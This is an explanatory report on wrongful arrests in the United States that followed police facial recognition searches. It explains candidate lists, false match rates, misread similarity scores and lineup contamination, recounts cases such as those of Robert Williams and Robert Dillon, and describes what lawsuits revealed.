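# How wrongful facial recognition arrests were discovered and what this shows about detecting AI failures

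## How police face searches work and how a wrong match leads to an arrest

Police in the United States use face recognition software to identify people in images of crimes. In a face search, an officer submits one image of an unknown person, and the software compares it with a large collection of photos of known people and returns those that look most like that person. Departments commonly tell officers to treat the result as a lead and to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. Even so, between 2019 and November 2026, officers arrested at least 16 people who had nothing to do with the crime, after a face search pointed to them. Some spent a night in jail, and one woman spent six months there.

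None of these arrests resulted from software alone. Someone usually chose a face from a list, an officer believed the choice, often a witness agreed with it, and in many cases a judge signed a warrant. People disagree about how to divide the blame. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) argues that critics who treat face recognition as a single point of failure misunderstand a tool designed to support an ordinary investigation. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argued in April 2026 that the tool spoils the investigation it should support, because a wrongly matched person resembles the culprit, which misleads the people who check the match.

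### From a video still to a chosen face

The case of Robert Williams shows the process in unusual detail because his lawsuit made the search records public. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 for a theft that a surveillance camera had recorded. Merino and colleagues use the court documents to reconstruct what happened.

The footage yielded three stills to serve as the probe image, the picture of the unknown person, and all three had few pixels on the face. The image analyst noted the poor quality, but the search went ahead. Refusing the image would have stopped the process at this step. According to a forensic standards body, facial recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the centers of the eyes, and stills from surveillance video often fall short of that. A poor image can make the software match the wrong person as well as miss the right one. *Face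 Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a slide deck from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows two different people receiving a high score when one of the images measures only 32 by 24 pixels.

The software then converted the probe into a template, a string of numbers that encodes the face, and compared it with the templates of the stored photos, known as the gallery. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million photos: current and expired driver's license and state ID photos, plus arrest photos. Each comparison produced a similarity score, and the photos with the highest scores made up the candidate list. In the Detroit case, two competing algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired license photo of Williams ranked ninth on one list. His current license photo was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list, and the second algorithm returned no photos of him.

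The two lists gave reason to doubt the match. Eight photos had scored higher than his, and a newer picture of him had not made the top 243. An expert affidavit published by the defense lawyers' association NACDL (2019) states that candidate lists can contain evidence in the defendant's favor, because the algorithm may have ranked somebody else as more similar.

A human analyst then had to decide whether to give investigators any name from the search results. The standards group SWGDE distinguishes automated recognition, which narrows the field to a few candidates, from facial comparison, in which a trained person studies the images for similarities and differences. Researchers told the UK Parliament in written evidence that the technology does not recognize faces in these settings and that human operators make the final decision. The Michigan analyst found several features that the probe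 and Williams's old photo had in common, and passed on his name as an investigative lead. Guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of police chiefs, describe this review as arguably the most important step.

### Why the list is never empty

Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that a police search has two settings: the number of photos to return and a cut-off score that a photo must reach to appear. With a well-chosen cut-off, a search for someone who is not in the gallery should return no photos. But investigators often search without a cut-off. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) note in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that it is effectively zero in investigative use because human reviewers go through the list.

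So a search of this kind always returns someone. If the culprit has no photo in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent of the crime. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100 percent, and therefore treats the algorithm and the reviewer as one system whose error rate depends on both. A cut-off score helps only if the operator keeps to it. In Grother's illustration of a search with Clearview AI, a commercial face search product, an operator gets no results at a cut-off of 45, lowers it to 42 and gets two leads.

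Even a cut-off that stays put lets errors through when the gallery is big enough. Call *f* the false match rate, the chance that a photo of the wrong person clears the cut-off in a single comparison, and *N* the number of photos. The expected number of false matches in one search is *fN*, and the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *N* is 49 million, as in Michigan, and *f* is 1 in 10 million, a value chosen only for illustration, a search produces 4.9 false matches on average. The chance of at least one is 99.3 percent, even though a single comparison almost never produces a false match.

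The real *f* may be much lower or much higher, and no single value fits everyone. From tests on 12 million good-quality mugshots, Grother and colleagues derived a rate of about 1 in 5 billion for the best algorithms of the time at a strict cut-off. At that rate, a search of 49 million photos has about a 1 percent chance of producing any false match. They caution that the calculation makes sense only for software that compares the probe with each photo in turn. For one algorithm at one fixed cut-off, Grother shows false match rates among men aged 20 to 35 ranging from around one in a million to about one in 1,600, depending on where the two men were born. The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true of human faces.

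Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed essentially every time if the right person is in the gallery, the stored photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate. An officer searching with a grainy still image does not know whether the right person is in the gallery, and the image quality may be inadequate.

### What "93 percent" means

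In December 2023 a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida told an officer in nearby Jacksonville Beach that a face search had produced "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon. The officer was looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had never been to the town. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July in Dillon's lawsuit, gives this account, which no court has tested yet. In Reno, Nevada, police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system flagged him as a "100 percent match" for another man, Futurism reported.

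A similarity score measures how close two templates are, on a scale that each developer invents. Grother illustrates this with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 scored the same pair at 0.562, which was a failure. Some vendors print their scores as percentages, which can lead people to misread 93 percent as a 93 percent chance that the two photos show the same man. The expert in the NACDL affidavit likewise points out that a score of 99 percent does not mean there is a 1 percent chance that the defendant is someone else.

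Getting from a score to a probability takes information that the score does not contain. One needs to know how often strangers score that high, how many strangers the software looked through, and how likely it was that the culprit was in the gallery in the first place. Let *p* be the chance that the gallery holds a photo of the culprit that would clear the cut-off. Absent any other evidence, the probability that a particular person above the cut-off is the one in the probe image is roughly

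*p* / (*p* + *fN*)

With *p* at one half, this comes to about 9 percent using the illustrative *fN* of 4.9, and about 98 percent using the far lower false match rate from the mugshot tests. The officer could see the same number on the screen in both situations. Even a certain identification would establish only who is in the picture, and that person may not have committed the crime.

### From a lead to an arrest

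Under Jacksonville Beach's written policy, search results were "strictly investigative leads". Sheriff T.K. Waters, whose office had run the search, told the local broadcaster Action News Jax what he would do if an officer offered a face recognition match as probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires: "I would probably kick you out of my office". Police therefore need evidence beyond the match, and the difficulty is deciding what counts.

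According to the ACLU, the officer in Dillon's case had evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the suspect. The restaurant's manager had described the suspect as a regular customer, but Dillon said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. He also said he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. License plate readers had not detected either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The suspect had apparently ordered through a mobile app, but nobody asked McDonald's for the account details. Following up on any of this could have cleared Dillon before he was charged.

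The officer relied on a photo lineup instead. A colleague showed six photos to the manager, who had been busy that night and had not followed the encounter with the child. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure".

The face search shapes the photo lineup, so a witness's pick is not the second, independent piece of evidence it appears to be. The software selects a person because he looks like the culprit. Police then add "fillers", photos of people known to be innocent, chosen because they look like the software's candidate. If the candidate is also innocent, he is still likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do, and a witness who picks the closest likeness will then pick him. A witness with a good memory can still reject a look-alike, so the lineup has some value. But a larger gallery produces closer look-alikes, and *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo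 Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which mistaken picks also became more likely. In more than half of the 15 cases that the ACLU counted, a witness wrongly picked the person from the search.

In other cases, including those of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey and Alonzo Sawyer in Maryland, an officer confirmed the lead simply by comparing the two pictures. This method has the same flaw, because two faces that software has paired for their likeness will tend to look alike to an officer too.

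Some lawmakers and police departments now require other evidence at this stage. Under an Indiana law that took effect in 2026, police who identify a suspect through face recognition may not hold a lineup unless they have other evidence against that person. Argueta and colleagues think a law like this might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. As part of its settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit no longer lets officers request a warrant based only on a face search and a lineup.

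The last check before an arrest is the judge who signs the warrant, and the judge depends on what officers include in the application. According to the ACLU, the application for Dillon's arrest cited the 93 percent and the manager's pick but left out the phone call, the license plate results and the remark about a regular customer. A judge signed it on August 1, 2024, and a sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home that month.

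In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky considered this kind of omission in a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he arrived at Osorio's name. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only lets the case go forward.

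That ruling might not have protected Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested over an auto theft. The office told Action News Jax that after the face search, both the victim and the victim's brother picked him from photo lineups. Prosecutors told the station that an "85%" match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough for probable cause. They dropped the case once evidence placed Richardson hundreds of miles away. The three pieces of evidence against him satisfied the rule that a match alone is not enough, because that rule does not require the additional evidence to be independent of the search.

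### Innocence, software and pattern

An error like this comes fully to light only when people establish that the person arrested is innocent, that police used face recognition, and that the case is part of a pattern. They can establish one of these facts without learning the next.

Kimberlee Williams, the woman who spent six months in jail, was arrested in Oklahoma in June 2021 on Maryland warrants for bank fraud. She had never been to Maryland. Yu and Wessler trace her arrest to a bank investigator who had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators, one of whom ran a face search and replied with her name. The bank investigator mentioned the software to police in one county. Police in two others heard only that someone had "recognized" her. The court that issued the warrant did not hear about the software either. Prosecutors could therefore drop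 every charge, as they eventually did, without the role of the search becoming known. (Dropping charges is also weaker than a finding of innocence, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.)

Jacksonville detectives arrested Willie Allen Lynch in 2015 over a fifty-dollar crack cocaine deal after a face search, and their use of the software became widely known. Lynch maintained that the match was false but, according to the ACLU, could not get enough material about the search to challenge it. It remains unsettled whether the software found the right man, and the ACLU does not include Lynch in its list of wrongful arrests.

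In Robert Williams's case, both facts were public by the summer of 2020. When Williams sued in 2021, supporters of the technology still called the arrest an unfortunate but isolated mistake, according to Yu and Wessler. Refuting that claim requires gathering and comparing cases from different police departments. The ACLU has done much of this work nationally.

In 2025, Merino and colleagues cited at least seven known wrongful arrests. Yu and Wessler listed 14 people in April 2026, and by July, after Richardson's case had become public, the ACLU counted 15. The ACLU does not name Osorio, and adding him makes 16 as of November 2026. Kimberlee Williams's arrest was almost five years old when it was added to the list, so the rise does not mean that the number of wrongful arrests doubled in that time. Sixteen is a minimum, because a case is counted only after someone has established that the person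 was innocent and that police used the software, and has made both facts public.

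## Case reports: how innocent people were cleared and learned that software was used

In most of the known cases, the evidence that cleared the person existed before the arrest. Michael Oliver already had tattoos covering his arms, and Jalil Richardson had time sheets proving he was at work in North Carolina. Someone, often a defense lawyer, still had to show this evidence to a person with the power to drop the charges. Those who were cleared might still not know that a face search had produced their name. Oliver found out almost a year after a judge dismissed his case.

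### Robert Williams's arrest and interrogation

On October 2, 2018, a man in a St. Louis Cardinals hat stole five watches during a two-minute visit to a Shinola store in Detroit. Police left the case inactive for five months, then ordered a facial recognition search that returned Robert Williams's expired license photo. The amended complaint ACLU lawyers filed for Williams in June 2023 describes what followed.

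A salesperson had talked with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but Shinola told the detective that it did not want to force its employees to appear in court. The detective turned instead to a security consultant who had only watched the video. One of the detective's colleagues had already told her that face recognition had produced a match. She compared the six photos in the lineup with a still from the video that she had brought along, and picked Williams. A magistrate approved a warrant in August 2019, but police did not act on it for more than four months. During that time, Detroit stopped allowing face searches for nonviolent thefts, but the police department did not require detectives to apply its new rules to searches they had already run.

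On January 9, 2020, officers phoned Williams's wife, Melissa, and then Williams himself at work. They refused to say why they were calling, and the couple thought the calls were a prank. The officers waited outside the house in Farmington Hills, a Detroit suburb, and arrested Williams in his driveway in front of Melissa and their daughters, aged two and five. The warrant was for felony larceny. A cellmate who had heard the officers talking told him that the case had to do with watches. The next morning he pleaded not guilty over a video link, represented by a lawyer who did not know what Williams had supposedly stolen either.

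Two investigators who were working on other shoplifting cases then took Williams to an interrogation room. One of them offered to explain the arrest only if Williams first agreed to make a statement. He signed a waiver. When they asked about Shinola, he said he had been to one of its stores once, in 2014. They showed him a still from the video, and he told them it was not him. Then they turned over the report from the face search, which had a picture of the thief next to Williams's old license photo.

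Accounts differ on what an officer said at this point. In Michigan Public's *Detroit Police arrested a man based on facial recognition* (2020), Williams recalls the officer flipping the sheet over and saying, "So the computer got it wrong too." He gave almost the same wording in NPR's *'The Computer Got It Wrong'* (2020). In both interviews the officer says this before Williams has responded to the sheet, and in the first it follows another jab ("So I guess that's not you either"), so it sounds like sarcasm. The complaint that the ACLU of Michigan sent to the Detroit police that same month describes an admission. According to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*, which quotes the complaint, the officer looked confused, told Williams that the computer had said it was him, and then acknowledged that "the computer must have gotten it wrong". The 2023 complaint's account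 of the interrogation mentions the sheet but not the remark.

The remark counts for more as an admission by the police if the officer was conceding rather than jeering. Either way, Williams learned of the face search in that room, from officers who had come to ask about other thefts and did not have to show him the report.

The officers realized they had the wrong man. According to CNN (2020), Williams later said that they looked at each other "like, 'oops'". But they told him they could not drop the charges because it was not their case, and sent him back to a cell. The jail released him on a personal bond about eight hours later, some 30 hours after his arrest.

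The charge was still pending when Victoria Burton-Harris, Williams's defense lawyer, went through the case file before the next hearing and found about half of it missing. Prosecutors dropped the case at that hearing, on January 23, but kept the right to refile it. Their office later told NPR that it dropped the case because the evidence was insufficient, partly because there was no live witness. According to the 2023 complaint, nobody explained to Williams that a computer had wrongly identified him.

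The story became public because Melissa Williams read up on face recognition after the arrest and contacted the ACLU of Michigan. The group filed its complaint on June 24, 2020, and the New York Times first reported the story, according to the ACLU's *Man Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*. The county prosecutor, Kym Worthy, apologized the same day.

Williams's lawyers, writing in the ACLU's *Wrongfully Arrested Because Face Recognition Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, thought he was unlikely to have found out about the software without the officer's remark. He could also have learned of it from the detective's warrant request, which mentioned a face recognition "hit". But Burton-Harris had asked three public offices for the missing records, and five months after the dismissal she still had not seen what the detective had sworn to. She told Michigan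 Public that she now routinely asks for face recognition evidence in her clients' cases and never gets any. Police may be withholding it or may have run no search, and a defense lawyer has little way of telling which.

### Bodies that did not match

Detroit police had made a similar mistake six months before they arrested Williams. In May 2019 someone reached into a teacher's vehicle, snatched the phone from his hands while it was recording, and threw it. Police ran a face search on a still from the video, the search returned Michael Oliver, 25, and the teacher then picked him out of a photo lineup, the Detroit Free Press reported.

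Oliver's court-appointed lawyer showed photos of him to the teacher and an assistant prosecutor, who both agreed that he was the wrong man, according to Engadget. StateScoop's *Facial recognition software tallies second wrongful arrest* notes that, unlike Oliver, the man in the video had no visible tattoos, and his hairstyle and build were also different. Lineup photos usually show little more than a face, so the teacher may not have been able to see Oliver's tattoos until the lawyer brought better photos.

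Oliver told CBS News that he first saw the image at a pretrial hearing, months after his arrest (*Wrongful arrest exposes racial bias in facial recognition technology*). The judge dismissed the case. The Free Press reported the face search in July 2020, weeks after Robert Williams's case made national news. The timing suggests that the publicity led people to re-examine older arrests.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in February 2023. She spent 10 hours in jail according to the Associated Press' *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025), and 11 according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. No witness had described a pregnant carjacker. The department itself says the lead detective knew this and did not go back to ask the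 witnesses. The case against her ended a month later, and police admitted she was the wrong suspect.

In August 2023, after Woodruff had sued, Police Chief James White confirmed at a press conference that a face search had been involved, but said the software had done what it was designed to do. He blamed the detective and the photo lineup, which he compared to putting a suspect's twin in front of a witness. The ACLU of Michigan blamed the department, accusing it of hiding its misuse of the technology and leaving the people it had harmed to expose the errors "case by case". The two explanations are compatible, because the lineup carried the risk White described only if a search had first picked out someone who looked like the suspect.

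In New York City, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a delivery man exposed himself to a woman. Like the culprit, Williams was Black and had a thick beard and braided hair. The victim thought the man weighed about 160 pounds, but Williams weighs 230, according to FlowingData's *Facial recognition software leads to wrong man arrested for flashing* (2025), relaying a New York Times report. Williams was also eight inches taller, according to Yu and Wessler. He spent more than two days in jail.

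Face recognition software compares faces, so a man's weight, height and arm tattoos have no effect on the score. An officer who checks the result by comparing two pictures of faces will also miss differences in these traits. These errors are the easiest to catch, because police already had a description or a video in each of these cases, and nobody needed an alibi, a laboratory or a records request to see the difference.

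### Proof of being somewhere else

The case against Jalil Richardson looked stronger. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax that the two eyewitnesses who picked him had each spent about 30 minutes with the culprit. But Richardson's lawyer used time sheets to show that Richardson was at work in North Carolina when someone sold the stolen car in Jacksonville, and prosecutors dropped the case. By then he had spent more than 50 days in jail. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children because of the arrest.

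The sheriff's office does not deny the face search, but says it is incorrect to assume that the search was the deciding factor. It points to the two witnesses' picks, though these were not independent of the search. In this case, the prosecutors confirmed the software's role. They named two cases, Richardson's and Robert Dillon's, in which the sheriff's face recognition had helped identify the wrong suspect.

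Angela Lipps was in custody for more than five months, although her bank had records that would clear her. US marshals arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for a series of bank frauds in which a woman had used a fake Army ID. According to a letter from the ACLU (2026) to the police chief of Montgomery County, Maryland, a Fargo detective had decided that a photo of Lipps looked like the woman in the security footage. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that she waited 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then produced bank records that placed her more than 1,200 miles from the crimes, and she was released on Christmas Eve, after losing her home, car and dog.

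That letter is mainly about Kimberlee Williams, the Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail. Her case shows how knowledge of the software can fail to reach the court.

The first fraudulent withdrawals took place in December 2019 at a SunTrust branch in Potomac, Maryland. A subscriber to Crimedex, the investigators' email list, replied with Williams's name. In March 2020, the bank's investigator wrote to a Montgomery County detective that she had been suggested in the reply "using facial recognition software" and then identified by a comparison of arrest photos with the bank's stills. He did not say who ran the search, which still they used, how many other candidates came up or who compared the photos.

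In an email that April, the detective wrote that he was unsure how the bank had arrived at Williams and that he would need "a separate verification". The ACLU found no sign that anyone carried one out. A second detective applied for the charges and told the court that the bank investigator had "developed Williams as the suspect". He cited an earlier arrest in Oklahoma for bad checks and his own comparison of the photos as support. A stranger had run one search and several people had agreed that the faces were alike, but a magistrate reading the detective's account could easily have thought that the bank had conducted an inquiry and a police officer had then checked it.

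Police in Anne Arundel County were in one of the two counties that had not heard about the software. In a separate letter to them, the ACLU (2026) argues that any meaningful follow-up would have shown officers that the lead came from face recognition. That seems right, since they could have asked the bank investigator, who knew and had already told Montgomery County.

Williams found out about the warrant on June 23, 2021, when she rode along on her daughter's food delivery to a military base in Lawton, Oklahoma, and the guards checked her ID. She spent 23 days in a local jail and was then taken to Maryland, "flown there in handcuffs", according to her statement quoted in The Banner. Her children found her a lawyer, who arranged for witnesses to testify that she had been in Oklahoma. She had spent that Christmas with her family in Lawton, and Facebook had recorded her location there. Montgomery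 County prosecutors dropped their case on October 14, before trial.

She remained in custody because the other two counties had charged her based on the same identification. Officers moved her to the jail in Prince George's County, where she stayed for another two months, until prosecutors in both counties dropped their cases in mid-December. When the first case ended, someone should have warned the other counties about the identification, but no one was responsible for doing so.

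The ACLU made the face search public in April 2026, using the bank investigator's memo as evidence. None of the dismissals had revealed the search, and the deadline for suing over malicious prosecution had already passed. Nobody has publicly identified the person who ran the search, so nobody can tell that person about the mistake or check what other names he or she has sent to Crimedex.

### Evidence from the scene and a withdrawn identification

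Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019, the earliest arrest on the ACLU's list. They had sent fingerprints and DNA for analysis but did not wait for the results, which would have pointed to someone else, according to Yu and Wessler. Such evidence can protect a suspect who has no alibi, because it comes from the culprit. Most of the other people described here relied on evidence about themselves, such as a tattoo or a bank record.

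In 2022, Maryland transit police asked Alonzo Sawyer's probation officer whether Sawyer was the man in their image, and the officer confirmed the match. The mistake was probably more persuasive because the officer had met Sawyer and so ought to have been a better judge than a detective with two photographs. The officer later withdrew the identification, but too late to prevent Sawyer's arrest and prosecution, the ACLU writes.

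### The disputed case of LaDonna Crutchfield

Detroit police agree that they arrested the wrong woman on January 23, 2024. They deny that software had anything to do with it.

The account of LaDonna Crutchfield's arrest comes mainly from Land's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), which her lawyer, Ivan Land, filed in federal court. Six officers came to her home, told her there was a warrant for her arrest and took her to a detention center. The police now acknowledge that there was no warrant. A detective showed her photos of a suspect in a shooting, a heavyset Black woman in a bonnet, and said she had to admit that it looked like her. But when he told her the date and time of the shooting, she said she had been at work and could prove it. He told his partner he did not believe she had done it. Crutchfield left about six hours after the officers knocked, and the next day the detective gave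 her a letter stating that she was not the person in the investigation.

One conversation about where she had been was enough to clear her. Robert Williams also had an alibi, since he was driving home from work when the watches were stolen, but the officers who arrested him never asked where he had been.

According to the complaint, "an unknown facial recognition database" had identified Crutchfield. But in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit alleges incorrect facial recognition led to woman’s arrest in Detroit* (2025), Assistant Chief Charles Fitzgerald said that a partial license plate from a beige Ford Fusion had led investigators to a house on the east side and from there to Crutchfield. In WXYZ's *DPD denies use of facial recognition as woman sues department*, he said they had compared her with an image from a video, without any software.

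Land's main evidence is an officer's report, which he obtained through a public records request that took more than five months. Most of it is blacked out, but it mentions a "database search" that led to Crutchfield. Land also argues that police must have used face recognition because they did no other investigation. This argument is weak because police can do careless work without face recognition. The "database search" could be a face search, but it could also be a lookup of license plates or driver records, which would fit Fitzgerald's story. The detective's comment about the likeness does not show which it was, since both sides say that someone compared pictures. However, the denial comes from the department that Crutchfield is suing. A full copy of the report or a log of the department's searches could probably settle the matter.

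Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* points out that several news outlets reported the face search as fact without corroboration. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also lists the arrest in its monitor of AI incidents, as *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025), though the entry notes the denial. Yu and Wessler do not list Crutchfield, and the count of 16 does not include her either. That count is one too low if Land is right, but if the police are right, the monitor has recorded an AI failure that did not happen.

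### People without strong proof

One well-documented case proves that this kind of error can happen. A dozen cases from different departments show a recurring sequence in which a search finds a look-alike, someone confirms the likeness, and nobody checks anything else. A collection of cases cannot show how often this happens.

Detroit police used face recognition in 333 violent crimes between October 2020 and December 10, 2023, according to department figures reported by Michigan Public. The only publicly known wrongful arrest from that period is Woodruff's. The share of face recognition arrests that were wrong would be higher than one in 333, or 0.3 percent, because many searches produce no arrest. Any wrongful arrests that never became public would raise it further.

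The second problem would matter most if known cases came mainly from people who could prove their innocence unusually well. Eleven of the 16 cases contain enough detail for a rough test. Kimberlee Williams, Lipps, Richardson, Dillon and Randal Quran Reid, whom Georgia police arrested on a Louisiana warrant, all lived far from the crime. Oliver, Woodruff and Trevis Williams had bodies that did not fit the culprit's. In Parks's case there was physical evidence. That makes nine people with strong proof and two, Robert Williams and Sawyer, with something less. (Yu and Wessler give only a place and a date for Jason Killinger, Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Beau Burgess and Christopher Gatlin, whom St. Louis police arrested in August 2021, and their list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio.)

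Nine to two looks lopsided, but what it means depends on how common strong proof is among all innocent people arrested after a face search:

odds of strong proof among known cases = odds among all cases × *r*

Here *r* is how many times more likely a case with strong proof is to become known than a case without it. Among the known cases, 9 have strong proof and 2 don't, so the odds are 4.5. If half of all the innocent people arrested had such proof, the odds among all cases would be 1, and *r* would be 4.5. If four in five had it, *r* would be about 1.1, and the known cases would be fairly representative. Nobody knows the true share, and even if someone did, an estimate from 11 cases would be rough.

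The way the software searches could also explain some of the imbalance. A search of a very large gallery can return a look-alike from anywhere in it, so many of the people it wrongly matches will live far from the crime. Those who could point to distance as evidence of their innocence may therefore be less unusual than they seem. The same is true of people whose build differed from the suspect's, because the software ignores build. Woodruff's case is harder to explain this way, because few women are eight months pregnant at any given time.

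A better reason to think that cases are missing is that some innocent people who can't prove where they were will plead guilty. Police arrested Robert Williams 15 months after the theft and Kimberlee Williams almost 18 months after the first withdrawals. Few people can reconstruct an ordinary day that long afterwards, and someone who lives alone near the scene and was at home that evening may have no way to prove it. Burton-Harris told Michigan Public that innocent people often plead guilty before they have had a chance to hire a lawyer who would fight for a dismissal. After a conviction, nobody has an obvious reason to ask how police identified the person.

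The seriousness of the charge also matters because it affects who gets out of jail to look for a lawyer. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all*, Robert Williams doubted that he would have been released if police had accused him of carjacking or attempted murder. Lipps and Kimberlee Williams stayed in custody, and even strong proof of their innocence was slow to clear them. If Richardson had been off work that day, prosecutors would still have had the match and both eyewitnesses.

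## Court records: what lawsuits and criminal cases brought out

The lawyers who sued Detroit on Robert Williams's behalf obtained far more records than his defense lawyer had, because a court can order a city to hand over its files.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the person suing sets out what he believes happened. His lawyers often mark their inferences with the phrase "upon information and belief". Police usually respond by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. In ruling on that request, the judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If the suit survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and witnesses answer questions under oath in depositions. After that, a judge may decide the case on the evidence, a jury may hear it, or the two sides may settle.

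How much a court filing proves depends on when it was written. A first complaint is one side's account. A complaint that lawyers amended after reading the other side's files is better supported, though they still chose what to include.

### What Detroit had to hand over

Williams sued the detective, the police chief and the city in April 2021. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawyers alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving out facts that cast doubt on the search result and the lineup. They also alleged that the city had no face recognition policy at the time and had not trained its officers in the risks.

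The figures given earlier for his search, including his ninth place on one candidate list, come from the court file. The detective's warrant request had mentioned only a "hit". A defense lawyer who had seen the list in January 2020 could have asked why police picked the ninth man and what they knew about the first eight.

Detroit also had to produce papers about its wider use of the technology, including 2017 solicitations to software vendors, slides from a policy review, and a memorandum about Williams's false arrest. The memorandum was addressed to James White, then an assistant chief, who was running the department when its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff three years later. Six people gave depositions on behalf of the city. This kind of testimony is useful because the organization must choose witnesses who can answer for it, so it cannot just point to an officer who has forgotten or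 left.

The ACLU, which represented Williams, says the evidence made it obvious that Detroit had no policy and had not trained its officers. No court ruled on this. Still, a city can disprove a claim that it had no policy by producing the policy.

The amended complaint of June 2023 also quotes a former Detroit police chief, James Craig, on what would happen if officers relied on the software alone. "I would say 96 percent of the time it would misidentify," he said, according to the ACLU. The number seems to be a rough estimate rather than a measured error rate. It is more useful as evidence of what the department's leadership believed about a tool its detectives were using to get warrants.

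Williams and Detroit settled on June 28, 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed to cover his lawyers' fees, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man’s facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* lists the other terms. Police may not arrest anyone based solely on a face search, or on a search followed directly by a photo lineup. They may not hold such a lineup without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology, including its higher error rates for people of color. The city also agreed to an audit of past cases.

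The settlement's restriction on lineups does the most to prevent a repeat of what happened to Williams. It requires officers to have outside evidence before showing a witness a lineup. If they needed that evidence only before an arrest, they could still show a witness a look-alike and treat her mistaken pick as a reason to keep looking for evidence against him.

The court can enforce the agreement for four years, so Williams's lawyers can return to the same judge if Detroit breaks it. But they would first have to find out about the violation, and the agreement binds only Detroit. Five weeks after the settlement, a Florida judge signed the warrant for Robert Dillon, based on a face search and a lineup.

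### From one officer's mistake to a city's practice

Jason Killinger's suit in Reno began over his arrest at a casino whose facial recognition system had flagged him as another man. The arresting officer has since attended a training session on facial recognition. He admitted that he would not make the same decision in a similar case, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. In late March 2026, Judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger's lawyers to add the City of Reno to the suit over its training practices.

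Adding the city as a defendant gives lawyers a reason to ask what happened to people other than their client. To hold a US city liable for an officer's violation of someone's rights, they must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation. This makes cities harder to sue, and it is hard to show a custom without evidence from other cases.

A lawsuit can also divide the defendants. An officer who says nobody taught him how the software works is defending himself but also helping the case against his employer. Such testimony is valuable because few other people can give it, though it also serves the officer's interests. According to Biometric Update's summary, Killinger's side accuses Reno police of "regularly using technology without even a rudimentary understanding of how it works". The officer's admission supports that claim only for his own training. The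 claim that his colleagues regularly made arrests in the same way is still an allegation.

### What a judge in Florida allegedly did not hear

The complaint in Dillon's case lists seven things that the Jacksonville Beach officer left out of his warrant application or misdescribed. The ACLU says he omitted Dillon's denial, the license plate results and the restaurant manager's remark that the suspect was a regular customer. The other alleged omissions concern the evidence he included.

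The probe image was of poor quality, with the suspect's face partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe the images came from phone photographs another officer had taken of a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. The Jacksonville Beach police had the footage, but according to the complaint the officer circulated the phone pictures instead. He also did not tell the judge that, under his department's policy, a search result was only a lead.

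The application called the lineup "sequential". In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one photo at a time and must compare each with her memory. A colleague showed the manager the six photos one by one, but then laid them all out together. This let her compare the faces with one another and choose the closest match, which is especially risky when the lineup includes a look-alike found by software.

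Last, the application stated that the manager had given "a similar suspect description as the victim". The manager had been busy with her work, but the judge could easily have concluded from this statement that she had watched the encounter. Nobody ever showed the child any photographs. The officer also wrote that the man the manager picked was "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", as if two sources had independently identified Dillon.

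When someone sues over omissions like these, courts generally take the false statements out of the application, add the missing facts and ask whether the result would still have justified an arrest. In Dillon's case, the manager's remark about a regular customer greatly weakens the grounds for arrest. If she knew the suspect as a regular, he was almost certainly not Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. If she did not know him well, her "100%" certainty rested on a few glimpses during a busy shift, more than two months before she saw the photos.

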